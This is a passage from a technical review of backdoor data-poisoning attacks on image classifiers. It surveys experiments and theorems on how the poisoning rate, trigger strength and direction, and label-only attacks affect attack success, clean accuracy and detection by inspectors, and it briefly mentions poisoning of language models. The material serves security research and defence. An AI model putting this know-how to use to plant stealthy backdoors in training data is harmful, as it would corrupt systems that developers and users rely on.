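More poison strengthens a backdoor until its ASR levels off. Whether it also lowers clean accuracy depends on how the poisoned images affect what the classifier learns about images without the trigger, and the effect is often very small. In a dirty-label attack, the training set may contain trucks labelled "bird", but every mislabelled truck carries the trigger and no correctly labelled truck does. The classifier can therefore fit every label by relying on the trigger when it is present and on ordinary features otherwise. Clean test images never contain the trigger, so the false labels need not affect how they are classified.

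### False labels with and without a trigger

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares this kind of poison with plain mislabelling. Khan and Abusaqer trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST and on 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing and accessories instead of ten digits. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) add up weighted pixel values, while a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. For the backdoor, Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square in the bottom right corner of randomly chosen images and relabelled them as class 0. For the mislabelling, called *label flipping*, they left the images unchanged and gave each a random wrong label. The table shows the results when 20% of the training images were poisoned, with losses in percentage points.

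| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy without poison | Loss from label flipping | Loss from backdoor | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.84% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.56% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.39% |
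| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

The 1,600 poisoned images outnumbered the clean images of class 0 by about two to one, yet most losses in clean accuracy were around a point or less. At 5%, 10% and 20% poisoning, the attack success rate was between 96.67% and 100%. Clean accuracy on MNIST never changed by more than 1.15 points, and the largest loss on Fashion-MNIST was 3.30 points.

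The position of the square probably helped. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) mentions that the bottom right corner of most MNIST images is blank. A linear classifier can therefore learn the backdoor from those few pixels without changing the weights it needs to recognise digits.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the trigger, because label flipping spread the false labels over all the classes, while the backdoor attack put them all in class 0. A tighter control would relabel the same images as class 0 without adding the square. Khan and Abusaqer also used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so a loss of half a percentage point is only ten images. False labels of either kind hardly affected the random forest's accuracy, so a small loss is not always due to the trigger.

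The ASR was already near its maximum at the smallest budget, so these results do not show a trade-off. For the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST, increasing the poison from 10% to 20% left the ASR at about 99.4% but raised the accuracy loss from 0.25 to 3.30 points.

When the ASR still has room to rise, a higher poisoning rate can increase it by much more than it lowers clean accuracy. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, increased the ASR by 9.64 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.40 points.

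### When poison uses up clean images

An attacker who alters existing images also reduces the number of clean ones. In CIFAR-10, a dirty-label attack at a 10% rate leaves 45,000 clean training images, and the altered images come from every class except the target. At this rate, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy only 0.73 points below their unpoisoned network's when the trigger was a BadNets patch, and 0.89 points below when it was blended into the whole image.

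Losing a tenth of the images might matter more on CIFAR-100, where the classes are smaller. Zhu and colleagues used the same 10% rate with a larger network and report clean accuracies of 73.14% for BadNets and 75.93% for the blended trigger. Accuracy was 77.53% under SIG, a clean-label attack that can alter only the 500 images of the target class. SIG altered the fewest images and had the highest accuracy, which fits the explanation, but BadNets and the blended trigger poisoned the same number of images and still differed by 2.79 points. Something else, such as the trigger itself or chance differences between training runs, must account for much of the variation.

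Clean-label attacks are a more direct test, because all the missing images come from one class. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) poisoned between 1,000 and 4,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in the target class. They tried nine triggers, including random noise of different strengths, a second picture mixed into the first, and a trigger optimised to be easy to learn. The table gives overall accuracy for four of them, with target-class accuracy in brackets. Strengths are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

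| Trigger | 1,000 poisoned | 2,000 poisoned | 3,000 poisoned | 4,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, strength 8 | 92% (91%) | 92% (91%) | 91% (90%) | 90% (88%) |
| Random noise, strength 32 | 91% (92%) | 90% (89%) | 89% (89%) | 89% (87%) |
| Second picture, 25% opacity | 92% (90%) | 91% (90%) | 89% (89%) | 88% (87%) |
| Optimised trigger, strength 16 | 92% (92%) | 90% (91%) | 90% (89%) | 89% (88%) |

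Accuracy falls slowly as the amount of poison increases. With the faintest noise, poisoning four times as many images lowered accuracy by about two percentage points overall and three in the target class. In the other experiments, an unpoisoned network of the same type reached 93% overall and 94% in the target class. Altering 80% of a class therefore lowered accuracy by roughly three to five points overall and five to seven in that class.

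The losses were similar for all nine triggers, which suggests that the number of clean images left matters more than how the attacker alters the others. Confirming this would require deleting the same images instead of altering them and checking whether accuracy falls as far. The target class makes up only a tenth of the test set, so its three-point loss accounts for about 0.3 points of the two-point overall loss. The other classes must have lost accuracy too.

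At the budgets that attackers normally need, the effect on clean accuracy is indistinguishable from noise. Yu and colleagues poisoned 300, 500 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with their optimised trigger at strength 16. The attack success rate rose from 86% to 93% and then 94%, while clean accuracy was 93%, 91% and 93%. The middle budget had the lowest accuracy, so the dip is more likely to be random variation than an effect of the poison.

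Their results on CIFAR-100 are harder to explain. When they poisoned 400 images, or 80% of the target class, accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. But the target class is only 1% of the test set, so misclassifying all of it would lower accuracy by at most one point. Most of the drop must have come from the other 99 classes or from differences between training runs. The drop also did not grow steadily with the budget. At a trigger strength of 8, accuracy was 71% with 300 poisoned images and 73% with 400.

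### A bound on the loss

Yu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the clean error of a network trained on clean-label poison. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the target class that the attacker poisons and $N$ the number of training images. Let $E_{\text{train}}$ be the network's error rate on the poisoned training set and $E_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on new clean images. For a network with $W$ units per layer, $D$ layers and $m$ classes, with probability of at least $1-\delta-O(1/N)$,

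$$E_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,E_{\text{train}}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left[\frac{WD\sqrt m}{1-\alpha}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{1-\alpha}}\right]\right).$$

The proof relies on the images that the attacker did not poison. If the attacker chooses images at random, the unpoisoned images in the target class are still a random sample of that class. The training set therefore contains a subset that follows the same distribution as clean data, and the standard theory of learning from random samples applies to it. As $\alpha$ grows, this subset shrinks and the guarantee weakens. The factor in front of the training error is 4 without poison, 4.5 when the attacker poisons 20% of the class, and 12 at 80%, and it grows without limit as that share approaches 100%.

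A weaker guarantee does not necessarily mean a higher error. If the network fits its training set perfectly, the first term is zero for any $\alpha$, and the remaining terms shrink as the dataset grows. The bound is also far too loose to predict accuracy on CIFAR-10. For a modest network with 100 units in each of 10 layers, the first term in the square brackets, divided by $\sqrt N$, is at least 14. Unless the constant hidden in the $O$ is tiny, the bound is then greater than 1, and every possible error rate satisfies it.

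A companion theorem bounds the share of triggered images that the network fails to assign to the target class. This bound contains a factor of $1/\alpha$, so it tightens with more poison, provided that the trigger meets certain conditions. Together the theorems imply a trade-off between the guarantees for clean accuracy and ASR, but an attacker with a fixed $\alpha$, a suitable trigger and enough data can make both high.

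### Altered images and added noise

Poisoned images with correct labels could still help the classifier learn the target class, since an image of a bird with a faint pattern over it still shows a bird. They help less if the alteration hides the bird's features, or if the trigger predicts the label so well that the classifier can rely almost entirely on it. As long as the class has many clean birds, the classifier still has to learn ordinary bird features to classify them.

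Wu and colleagues suggest that a backdoored network fits clean data very well up to some poisoning rate and less well beyond it. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the network classified 99% of a set of clean images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate but only 92% at 10%. They used these images to fine-tune the network in a later defence, so the figures measure how well it fitted clean data and are not ordinary test accuracies. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, a 10% rate leaves no clean images in the target class.

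The strength of the alteration can also matter. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) reports lower accuracy and a higher ASR with more poison and stronger alterations, as a trade-off requires. Accuracy fell steadily on the other classes but varied on the target class. The paper limits these findings to the one kind of alteration it tested.

Some attacks alter more images than the stated budget suggests. WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture, and Dynamic, which gives each picture a different trigger, also add triggers to extra images that keep their true labels, to make the backdoor harder to isolate. According to Zhu and colleagues, these extra images make up another 20% of the training set for WaNet and 10% for Dynamic. A WaNet attack with a nominal rate of 10% therefore alters 30% of the images.

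The extra images did not consistently lower clean accuracy at that rate. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured 89.71% accuracy for WaNet on their smallest network, 0.75 points below BadNets, and the gap was 0.15 points on a larger network. On CIFAR-100, WaNet's accuracy was 1.12 points higher than that of BadNets.

Zhu and colleagues did find clear losses at much higher rates, with accuracy falling once the poisoning rate passed 30% for WaNet and 40% for Dynamic. They attribute the losses to how few images remain clean, which at a 50% rate is only 30% under WaNet and 40% under Dynamic. But all the networks in that series were trained with the paper's defence, which adds a small side branch to absorb the backdoor and discards it after training, so the losses do not show what the poison would do to an undefended network. The defence even reversed the usual relationship for BadNets and the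 blended trigger, whose networks were less accurate at 1% poisoning than at higher rates. Zhu and colleagues think this happened because the backdoor was weak at 1%, so the side branch absorbed some ordinary knowledge instead.

*Research on Impact of Backdoor Poisoning Ratio on Deep Learning Model* (2025) proposes a "necessary poisoning ratio" of 0.2 to 0.3 for CIFAR-10, which would be 10,000 to 15,000 images. As the ratio increased, average accuracy fell from 73% to 71% and the attack success rate (ASR) rose to about 81%. These accuracies are far below the usual standard on this dataset, so the results are a poor guide to better networks. Attackers also rarely need to poison so many images. Other attacks have exceeded an ASR of 90% on CIFAR-10 with a few dozen, so the ratio is "necessary" only in that setup.

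### False labels on unmarked images

Clean accuracy suffers most reliably when the attacker can change labels but not images. This could happen when a company collects its own images and pays an outside firm to label them. Because the attacker cannot add a trigger to the training images, *clean-image* attacks choose a natural feature, such as cloudy weather, and change the labels of training images that already have it.

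The drawback for the attacker is that ordinary test images have the feature too. Let $q$ be the fraction of the test set that has the feature and belongs to other classes, $s$ the fraction of those images that the classifier assigns to the target class, and $a$ the fraction it would otherwise have classified correctly. The loss of clean accuracy by this route is then roughly

$$q\times s\times a.$$

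$q$ is practically zero for an artificial trigger because almost no clean picture contains the trigger. For a natural feature, $q$ grows with the number of labels the attacker changes.

The attack in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* relabelled the 5% of CIFAR-10 images that best matched a simple pattern of brightness in one corner. When test images from other classes had the pattern naturally, a standard convolutional network assigned 89.9% of them to the target class. These images should make up about 4.5% of the test set, so the backdoor would send around 4% of all test images to the wrong class, though the network would have misclassified some of them anyway. When the attacker edited other images to add the pattern, the success rate was only 48.2%.

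As the share of false labels rose from 2% to 5%, both success rates rose and clean accuracy fell slightly. According to the paper, too many false labels cause a severe drop in performance.

An attacker can reduce the loss of clean accuracy by choosing the false labels more carefully. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) selects labels that steer training towards the result that ordinary triggered images would have produced. Its attack changed 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels, or 1,000 images, and reached an ASR of 99.4% while lowering clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The 5,000 triggered images in the BadNets experiment lowered it by 0.73 points, so the drop per false label was about twelve times as large without a trigger, though the networks were different.

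Later tests were less favourable to this method. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, compared clean-image attacks on six datasets. They found that earlier methods, including that of Jha and colleagues, often lost more than 8 points of accuracy on average before the ASR passed 50%. Even on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the earlier attacks worked, the loss was more than 5 points. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of networks, since Xu and colleagues found that the older method works much better if the attacker prepares it on the same kind of network that the victim trains.

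Among those earlier methods, a higher ASR came with a larger loss of accuracy, which is a trade-off by the definition used for other attacks. Xu and colleagues then showed that this trade-off is avoidable. They trained a generative model to find natural variation that is easy to detect but has little to do with the class of the image, such as a certain background colour. On CIFAR-10, they changed the labels of 0.5% of the images outside the target class, or about 225 images. The ASR was 97.9%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

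The formula for the loss shows why this works. If only 0.5% of the images in other classes have the feature, the backdoor can cause the classifier to misclassify roughly 0.45% of the test set, unless the classifier learns a broader rule than the attacker intended. However, Xu and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage at test time, because the program that adds the feature to an image also receives the image's true class. This advantage does not affect the loss in accuracy, but the ASR might be lower without it.

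### Whether accuracy or detection limits the budget

A trade-off exists over a range of budgets only when the ASR is still rising and the extra poison also changes how the classifier handles images without the trigger. This change can occur when the poison leaves a class with too few clean images or attaches false labels to features that clean images share, or when the attack adds many other altered images. With an artificial trigger and a few hundred poisoned images among tens of thousands, these effects are usually too small to measure. By the time they are measurable, the ASR has often levelled off. The first-order analysis in the mathematical literature gives a similar result for small budgets.

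Clean accuracy is also a weak warning sign for the victim. A developer who does not know which images are poisoned cannot train a comparison model without them, as researchers do, and so has only a rough idea of what accuracy to expect.

A small budget also helps attackers avoid detection. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) treats the poisoning rate as a crucial indicator of stealth, because fewer poisoned images are easier to hide from people and automated checks. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) makes the same argument about text. In its experiments, clean accuracy stayed at around 90% on all three datasets as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 10%, while the ASR on a hate-speech dataset rose from 0 to about 60%. However, the larger budget made it more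 likely that someone reading the data would notice the poison.

Simple probability shows how quickly that chance grows. If an inspector looks at $n$ images drawn at random from $N$, of which $P$ are poisoned, the probability of drawing at least one poisoned image is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{P}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

An inspector who draws 100 random images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 has a 4% chance of drawing at least one poisoned image if 20 are poisoned, 63% if 500 are, and more than 99.9% if 5,000 are. The chance is higher if the inspector draws only from images with the target label. If 500 of those images are dirty-label poison, a sample of 100 contains about nine on average. These figures are upper limits on detection, because the inspector must also recognise a poisoned image, which is difficult if the label is correct and the trigger is faint.

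Larger budgets can also help automated defences. Zhu and colleagues found that as the poisoning rate rose, their side branch captured the backdoor faster and more completely, and protected the main network better. But Wu and colleagues report that CLP, a defence that repairs a trained network without using any images, had more difficulty lowering the ASR at higher poisoning rates.

Detection therefore seems more likely than lost accuracy to limit the budget for attacks with an artificial trigger, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Lost accuracy is more likely to limit clean-image attacks, where each additional false label makes the backdoor's natural trigger more common among ordinary images.

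## What mathematical models say about the trade-off

An experiment shows how a poisoning budget affects one network on one dataset. Researchers can derive the effect of any budget from a mathematical model, but only by simplifying the data and the classifier with assumptions that real networks rarely meet.

The simplest model treats the poisoned training data as a mixture. A fraction $\rho$ of the images carry the trigger and the target label, and the rest are clean. Let $R_{\text{clean}}$ be a classifier's error rate on clean images and $R_{\text{backdoor}}$ its error rate on triggered images, where every answer except the target class is an error. Its error rate on the mixture is then the weighted average

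$$R_{\text{poisoned}}=(1-\rho)\,R_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,R_{\text{backdoor}}.$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so neither can exceed the total:

$$(1-\rho)\,R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{poisoned}},\qquad \rho\,R_{\text{backdoor}}\le R_{\text{poisoned}}.$$

Suppose the classifier gets 5% of the mixture wrong and the poisoning rate is 1%. The inequality for clean images limits their error rate to 5.05%. The inequality for triggered images gives a limit of 500%, which has no effect because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

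A small poisoned share therefore guarantees good clean accuracy but not a working backdoor. At a 1% rate, a backdoor that failed on every triggered image would add only one percentage point to the average error on the mixture, so that error could be 5% whether the backdoor always worked or never did. To guarantee an ASR of 90%, the average error would have to be at most 0.1%. Networks often fit their training sets that closely, poisoned images included, but the trigger may still fail on new images.

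### Where the triggered images land

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this argument in theorems about a dirty-label attack on a two-class classifier. The trigger is a fixed vector $\eta$ that the attacker adds to each poisoned image. The classifier estimates the probability that an image belongs to the non-target class. Its *risk* $r$ is the average gap between its estimate and the best possible one, so unlike an error rate, $r$ can approach zero even when some images are ambiguous.

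The theorems need an extra term because the best estimate for the mixture is not always the best for clean images. If some triggered images look like clean images of another class, the same kind of picture appears with two different labels, and even a perfect learner has to compromise. With squared error as the measure of the gap, the upper bounds are

$$r_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{r_{\text{poisoned}}+C\,h}{1-\rho},\qquad r_{\text{backdoor}}\le\frac{r_{\text{poisoned}}+C\,h}{\rho}.$$

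$C$ is a constant, equal to 2 for squared error. $h$ measures how far clean images spread in the direction of the trigger. It is the probability that a clean image lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average in that direction, for whichever class has the higher probability. The bounds apply if the trigger is long enough compared with the distance between the class averages, or if it does not point along the line between them.

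These bounds depend strongly on trigger size. Suppose clean images follow a normal distribution in the trigger's direction. If the trigger is eight standard deviations long, $h$ is about 0.046, and at a 1% poisoning rate the overlap term adds 9.1 to the bound on the backdoor risk. That bound is useless, because squared error between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Doubling the trigger's length cuts the added term to 0.013 and the corresponding term for clean images from 0.09 to about 0.0001.

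Wang and colleagues also proved lower bounds. For squared error, they have the form

$$r_{\text{clean}}\ge C_1\rho^{2}g^{2}-C_2\sqrt{r_{\text{poisoned}}},\qquad r_{\text{backdoor}}\ge C_1(1-\rho)^{2}g^{2}-C_2\sqrt{r_{\text{poisoned}}}.$$

Here $g$ is the lowest density of clean images near the place to which the trigger moves an average image, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that do not depend on $\rho$. If clean images are common there, some damage is unavoidable, and it shifts from the backdoor to clean images as $\rho$ grows.

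From these bounds, Wang and colleagues conclude that the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data determine how well an attack works. A larger trigger improves both clean performance and backdoor success because it moves the poisoned images further from the clean ones. In their test of a square patch on CIFAR-10, brightening the patch from 15 to 30 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale raised backdoor success from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%.

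For normally distributed classes, the best trigger direction is the one in which clean images vary least, because a trigger of a given size stands out most there. In a simulation with 100 training points, 20% of them poisoned on average, the backdoor error was lowest when the trigger pointed in that direction. That direction was also perpendicular to the line between the class averages, so it is unclear from the simulation which of the two properties explains the low error.

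The theorem also gives how large such a trigger must be. For a fixed poisoning rate and $n$ training images, an attack succeeds if the squared length of the trigger is above a certain multiple of $\ln n$ and fails if it is below a smaller multiple. The required length grows with $n$ because success is measured against an unpoisoned classifier, whose risk falls as it receives more data. The growth is slow because the length scales with $\sqrt{\ln n}$, which rises by only 19% when the training set grows from 50,000 images to 5 million.

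In the extreme case, clean images do not vary at all in some direction. Any trigger in that direction succeeds, however faint, because no clean image overlaps with the triggered ones. The corner pixels of MNIST digits come close to this case because they are blank in nearly every image.

These theorems assume a fixed poisoning rate, so the number of poisoned images grows with the dataset, and they do not settle what happens when that number stays fixed. With $P$ poisoned images among $n$, dividing by $\rho$ means multiplying by $n/P$. For the many standard learning methods whose risk falls more slowly than $1/n$, the bound on the backdoor risk then gets worse as clean data are added. But the lower bound does not grow without limit as $\rho$ shrinks, so the theory doesn't prove that a small count must fail either. Wang and colleagues left the case of a vanishing poisoning rate open and conjectured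 that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

### How strong a trigger must be

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, use a model simple enough to solve exactly, which lets them calculate how strong a trigger must be for a given amount of poison. The model has two classes of equal size, with images normally distributed around means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the source class, shifts those images by a distance $\alpha$ in a chosen direction $v$, and relabels them as the target class. The overall poisoning rate is therefore $\pi/2$, and poisoned images make up $\pi/(1+\pi)$ of the target class after relabeling.

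The classifier computes

$$f(x)=w^{\top}x+\frac{\beta}{2}\left(u^{\top}x\right)^{2}+c$$

and picks a class by the sign of the result. The term $w^{\top}x$ is an ordinary weighted sum of pixel values. The squared term measures how far the image lies from zero in the direction $u$, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts. If $\beta$ is zero, the classifier is linear. This corresponds to *lazy* training, in which a network's internal features hardly change and training adjusts only how the network combines them. In the other case, *feature learning*, the network develops features suited to the data. Seddik and Seddik represent it by pointing $u$ at the trigger and letting training choose the other parameters.

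Two numbers summarise the data. The signal strength $S$ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint between them, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary scatter. The trigger scale $T$ converts the trigger's strength $\alpha$ into the same units, giving it a size of $\alpha T$. The unpoisoned classifier has a clean accuracy of $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the baseline ASR is $\Phi(-S)$. With $S=1.5$, the clean accuracy is 93.3% and the baseline ASR is 6.7%.

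The *budget curve* gives the smallest trigger strength that reaches a chosen ASR at each value of $\pi$. For small $\pi$ the two curves are

$$\alpha_{\text{linear}}=\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{2k}{\pi}\right)^{1/2},\qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}}=\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4k}{\pi}\right)^{1/4}.$$

The constant $k$ depends on the target ASR, $a$, and on $S$:

$$k=\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{S\,\bigl(S+\Phi^{-1}(a)\bigr)}{1+2S^{2}}.$$

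For an ASR of 90%, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ is 1.28. With $S=1.5$, $\kappa$ is about 0.759 and $k$ about 3.14. Taking $T=1$, the required strengths in standard deviations are:

| Poisoned fraction of source class, $\pi$ | Linear classifier | With feature learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

An attacker who uses one-hundredth as many poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong with feature learning.

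The exponents differ because the two classifiers respond differently to the trigger. In the linear classifier, the poisoned images tilt the weights towards the trigger in proportion to $\pi\alpha$. The trigger shifts a test image by $\alpha$, so the tilt changes the image's score in proportion to $\pi\alpha^{2}$. To keep that change constant as $\pi$ falls, $\alpha$ must grow as $\pi^{-1/2}$. With feature learning, training makes $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^{2}$, and the squared term for a triggered image is about $\alpha^{2}$. Their product is proportional to $\pi\alpha^{4}$, so $\alpha$ only needs to grow as $\pi^{-1/4}$.

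Feature learning makes the attack easier but hardly changes its maximum success rate. As the trigger becomes stronger, the ASR in both cases approaches the same maximum for small $\pi$, about 98.5% when $S=1.5$. The attack fails on the remaining images because their ordinary scatter places them too far from the target class.

The best direction for the trigger follows from

$$T=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v},$$

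where $\Sigma$ describes how images vary within a class. $T$ is largest where they vary *least*, so a trigger in such a direction needs the lowest strength. Seddik and Seddik describe it the other way round, with triggers cheapest in directions where the data already vary, but their formula agrees with the theorem of Wang and colleagues. It also agrees with the checkerboard attack of Yang and colleagues, whose separation measure has the same form as $(\alpha T)^2/2$.

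Pointing $u$ exactly at the trigger is an idealisation. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ along with everything else at $\pi=0.1$, its overlap with the ideal direction was 0.95 for a trigger of four standard deviations and 0.64 for one of sixteen. But the lower budget curve applies once the overlap is above roughly $\pi^{1/4}$, which is about a third at $\pi=0.01$ and a tenth at $\pi=0.0001$. A network therefore needs to have learned less of the trigger as a feature when there is less poison.

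### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the model on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They estimated the averages and the variation of each pair and generated 10,000 training points from normal distributions with those values. They used the direction of greatest variation as the trigger. The table shows the results with 1% of the source class poisoned.

| Image data | Trigger strength $\alpha$ | ASR, linear | ASR, feature learning | Clean accuracy, linear | Clean accuracy, feature learning |
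|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover and coat | 1 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover and coat | 5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ship and bird | 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ship and bird | 5 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Feature learning makes a large difference to the attack success rate, especially on MNIST at a trigger strength of 1, where it raised the rate from 0.15 to 0.97. The required trigger strength also closely followed the two predicted exponents for $\pi$ from 0.01 to 0.36.

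These tests check the algebra and the effect of a finite sample more than whether photographs behave this way, because the generated points already satisfy the model's assumption of normal distributions. According to the theorems, both classifiers should also have the same clean accuracy to first order, but on MNIST it was 0.85 for the linear one and 0.97 with feature learning. The two therefore differ in something besides their response to the trigger, which may also explain part of the gap in ASR.

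A further experiment addresses the first weakness by training a neural network in both the lazy and the feature-learning regime. At every poison fraction tested, feature learning lowered the trigger strength needed for an ASR of 0.6 or 0.9. This supports the direction of the result for more complicated networks than the theorem's. The required strength at $\pi=0.0001$ is still an extrapolation, because that fraction is a hundred times smaller than the smallest one in the fitted curves.

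### When clean accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues conclude that a large poisoning rate damages performance on clean data. Seddik and Seddik prove that clean accuracy is

$$\Phi(S)+O(\pi^{2}),$$

so poisoning has no first-order cost. The two results describe different ranges of the same curve. A first-order cost would be proportional to $\pi$, so that a tenth of the poison would do a tenth of the damage. With a second-order cost, a tenth of the poison does about a hundredth of the damage, at least while $\pi$ is small. The loss can be negligible at 1% and serious at 50%.

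In the model of Seddik and Seddik, poisoning does not change clean accuracy to first order. False labels make the classifier slightly more likely to predict the target class, so its accuracy falls on source-class images and rises on target-class images. For small $\pi$ these changes are equal in size, and they average to zero because both classes count equally. With $S=1.5$ and $\pi=0.01$, each change is about 0.28 percentage points to first order.

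The exact formulas for the linear classifier show how this breaks down with more poison. For a trigger of five standard deviations and $S=1.5$, they give:

| $\pi$ | ASR | Accuracy, source class | Accuracy, target class | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.01 | 14.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 89.8% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 78.0% | 96.1% | 87.1% |

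Average accuracy falls by 0.07 points at $\pi=0.01$ and by 1.7 points at $\pi=0.1$. Ten times as much poison therefore does about 25 times as much damage, which is more than the 10 times a linear cost would give but less than the 100 times a square law would give, because higher-order terms already matter. Between $\pi=0.01$ and $\pi=0.5$, the ASR rises while clean accuracy falls, but the attacker could avoid much of this trade-off by using a stronger trigger and less poison.

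The lower bound of Wang and colleagues also contains $\rho^{2}$ when the loss is squared error, but for a different reason. Mislabelled images change the best probability estimate in proportion to $\rho$, and squared error squares that change, without any cancellation between classes. Both results are consistent with the tiny accuracy losses seen in experiments at ordinary budgets, though neither predicts the size of these losses in a real network.

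First-order results show that poisoning can weaken a classifier's weights on the clean signal, but clean accuracy need not fall at the same rate. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a model trained with squared error and finds that more poison at a fixed trigger strength lowers the alignment of the weights with the clean signal. The weight on the clean signal also shrinks in the linear classifier of Seddik and Seddik, in proportion to $1-\pi$. Accuracy depends on the size of the clean signal relative to everything else in the score, because dividing every weight and the constant $c$ by the same number leaves every decision unchanged.

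*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also finds that a higher poisoning rate can increase the weights' alignment with a weak trigger but decrease their alignment with a strong one. Lower alignment does not necessarily mean a lower ASR, because a strong trigger needs less alignment to change the model's answer.

### Does feature learning explain near-constant counts?

Seddik and Seddik present their result as explaining why, as Souly and colleagues found, the number of poisoned samples needed to backdoor a language model barely changes as the clean data grow. Their formulas support a weaker conclusion, because they describe a classifier trained on the whole distribution, with no sample size. The number of poisoned samples therefore does not appear in the formulas and has to be supplied separately.

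Suppose an attacker poisons 50 source-class images. If the class contains 5,000 images, $\pi$ is 0.01, and with the values used above the required strength is 6.0 standard deviations. If the class grows to 500,000 images and the attacker still poisons 50, $\pi$ falls to 0.0001 and the required strength rises to 18.8. For the linear classifier, the same change raises the required strength from 25.1 to 251. Feature learning therefore makes the increase much smaller but does not remove it.

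If the attacker keeps the same trigger, $\alpha$ is fixed, and both formulas give a single value of $\pi$ for a given ASR. A hundred times as much clean data would then require a hundred times as many poisoned images, which keeps the *rate* constant rather than the count. Souly and colleagues did not make their trigger phrase stronger for larger models, so their result needs another explanation, such as how training on individual examples works. Image attackers also cannot strengthen a trigger indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum.

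The paper's practical warning holds even without this link. A defender who uses a linear approximation to estimate how visible a trigger must be will overestimate the required visibility if the network learns features. In the worked example, the overestimate is about fourfold at $\pi=0.01$ and thirteenfold at $\pi=0.0001$.

### When one poisoned sample is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, took up the question that Wang and colleagues left open. They proved that a single poisoned sample can plant a backdoor even if the attacker has seen none of the clean data. The attacker does need some general facts, including the number of training samples $n$, the largest length $R$ of a clean sample treated as a vector, the training method and the range of the model's outputs.

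The poisoned sample in this theorem is the trigger itself, a long vector in a random direction with the target label, rather than an ordinary image with a mark on it. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of that vector to an input. The proof relies on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given sample. Clean samples therefore have little influence on the classifier in that direction, and one sufficiently long poisoned sample can outweigh them all.

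For a linear classifier trained with a standard penalty on large weights, a sufficient length is any positive $r$ that satisfies

$$r\,(r-n\tau R)>\frac{1}{C}.$$

In this formula, $C$ sets how much training errors count compared with the penalty on large weights, and $\tau$ limits how closely any clean sample lines up with the poisoned one, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). If the limit holds, the trigger works on every clean input within the assumed range.

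The length of the poisoned samples makes up for their small number. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For a 99% chance that none of 50,000 such images lines up with a random direction by more than $\tau$, $\tau$ must be about 0.09. The guarantee then requires a poisoned sample roughly 4,700 times as long as the longest clean one. No real image could be that long, and a simple check of pixel values would expose the poisoned sample.

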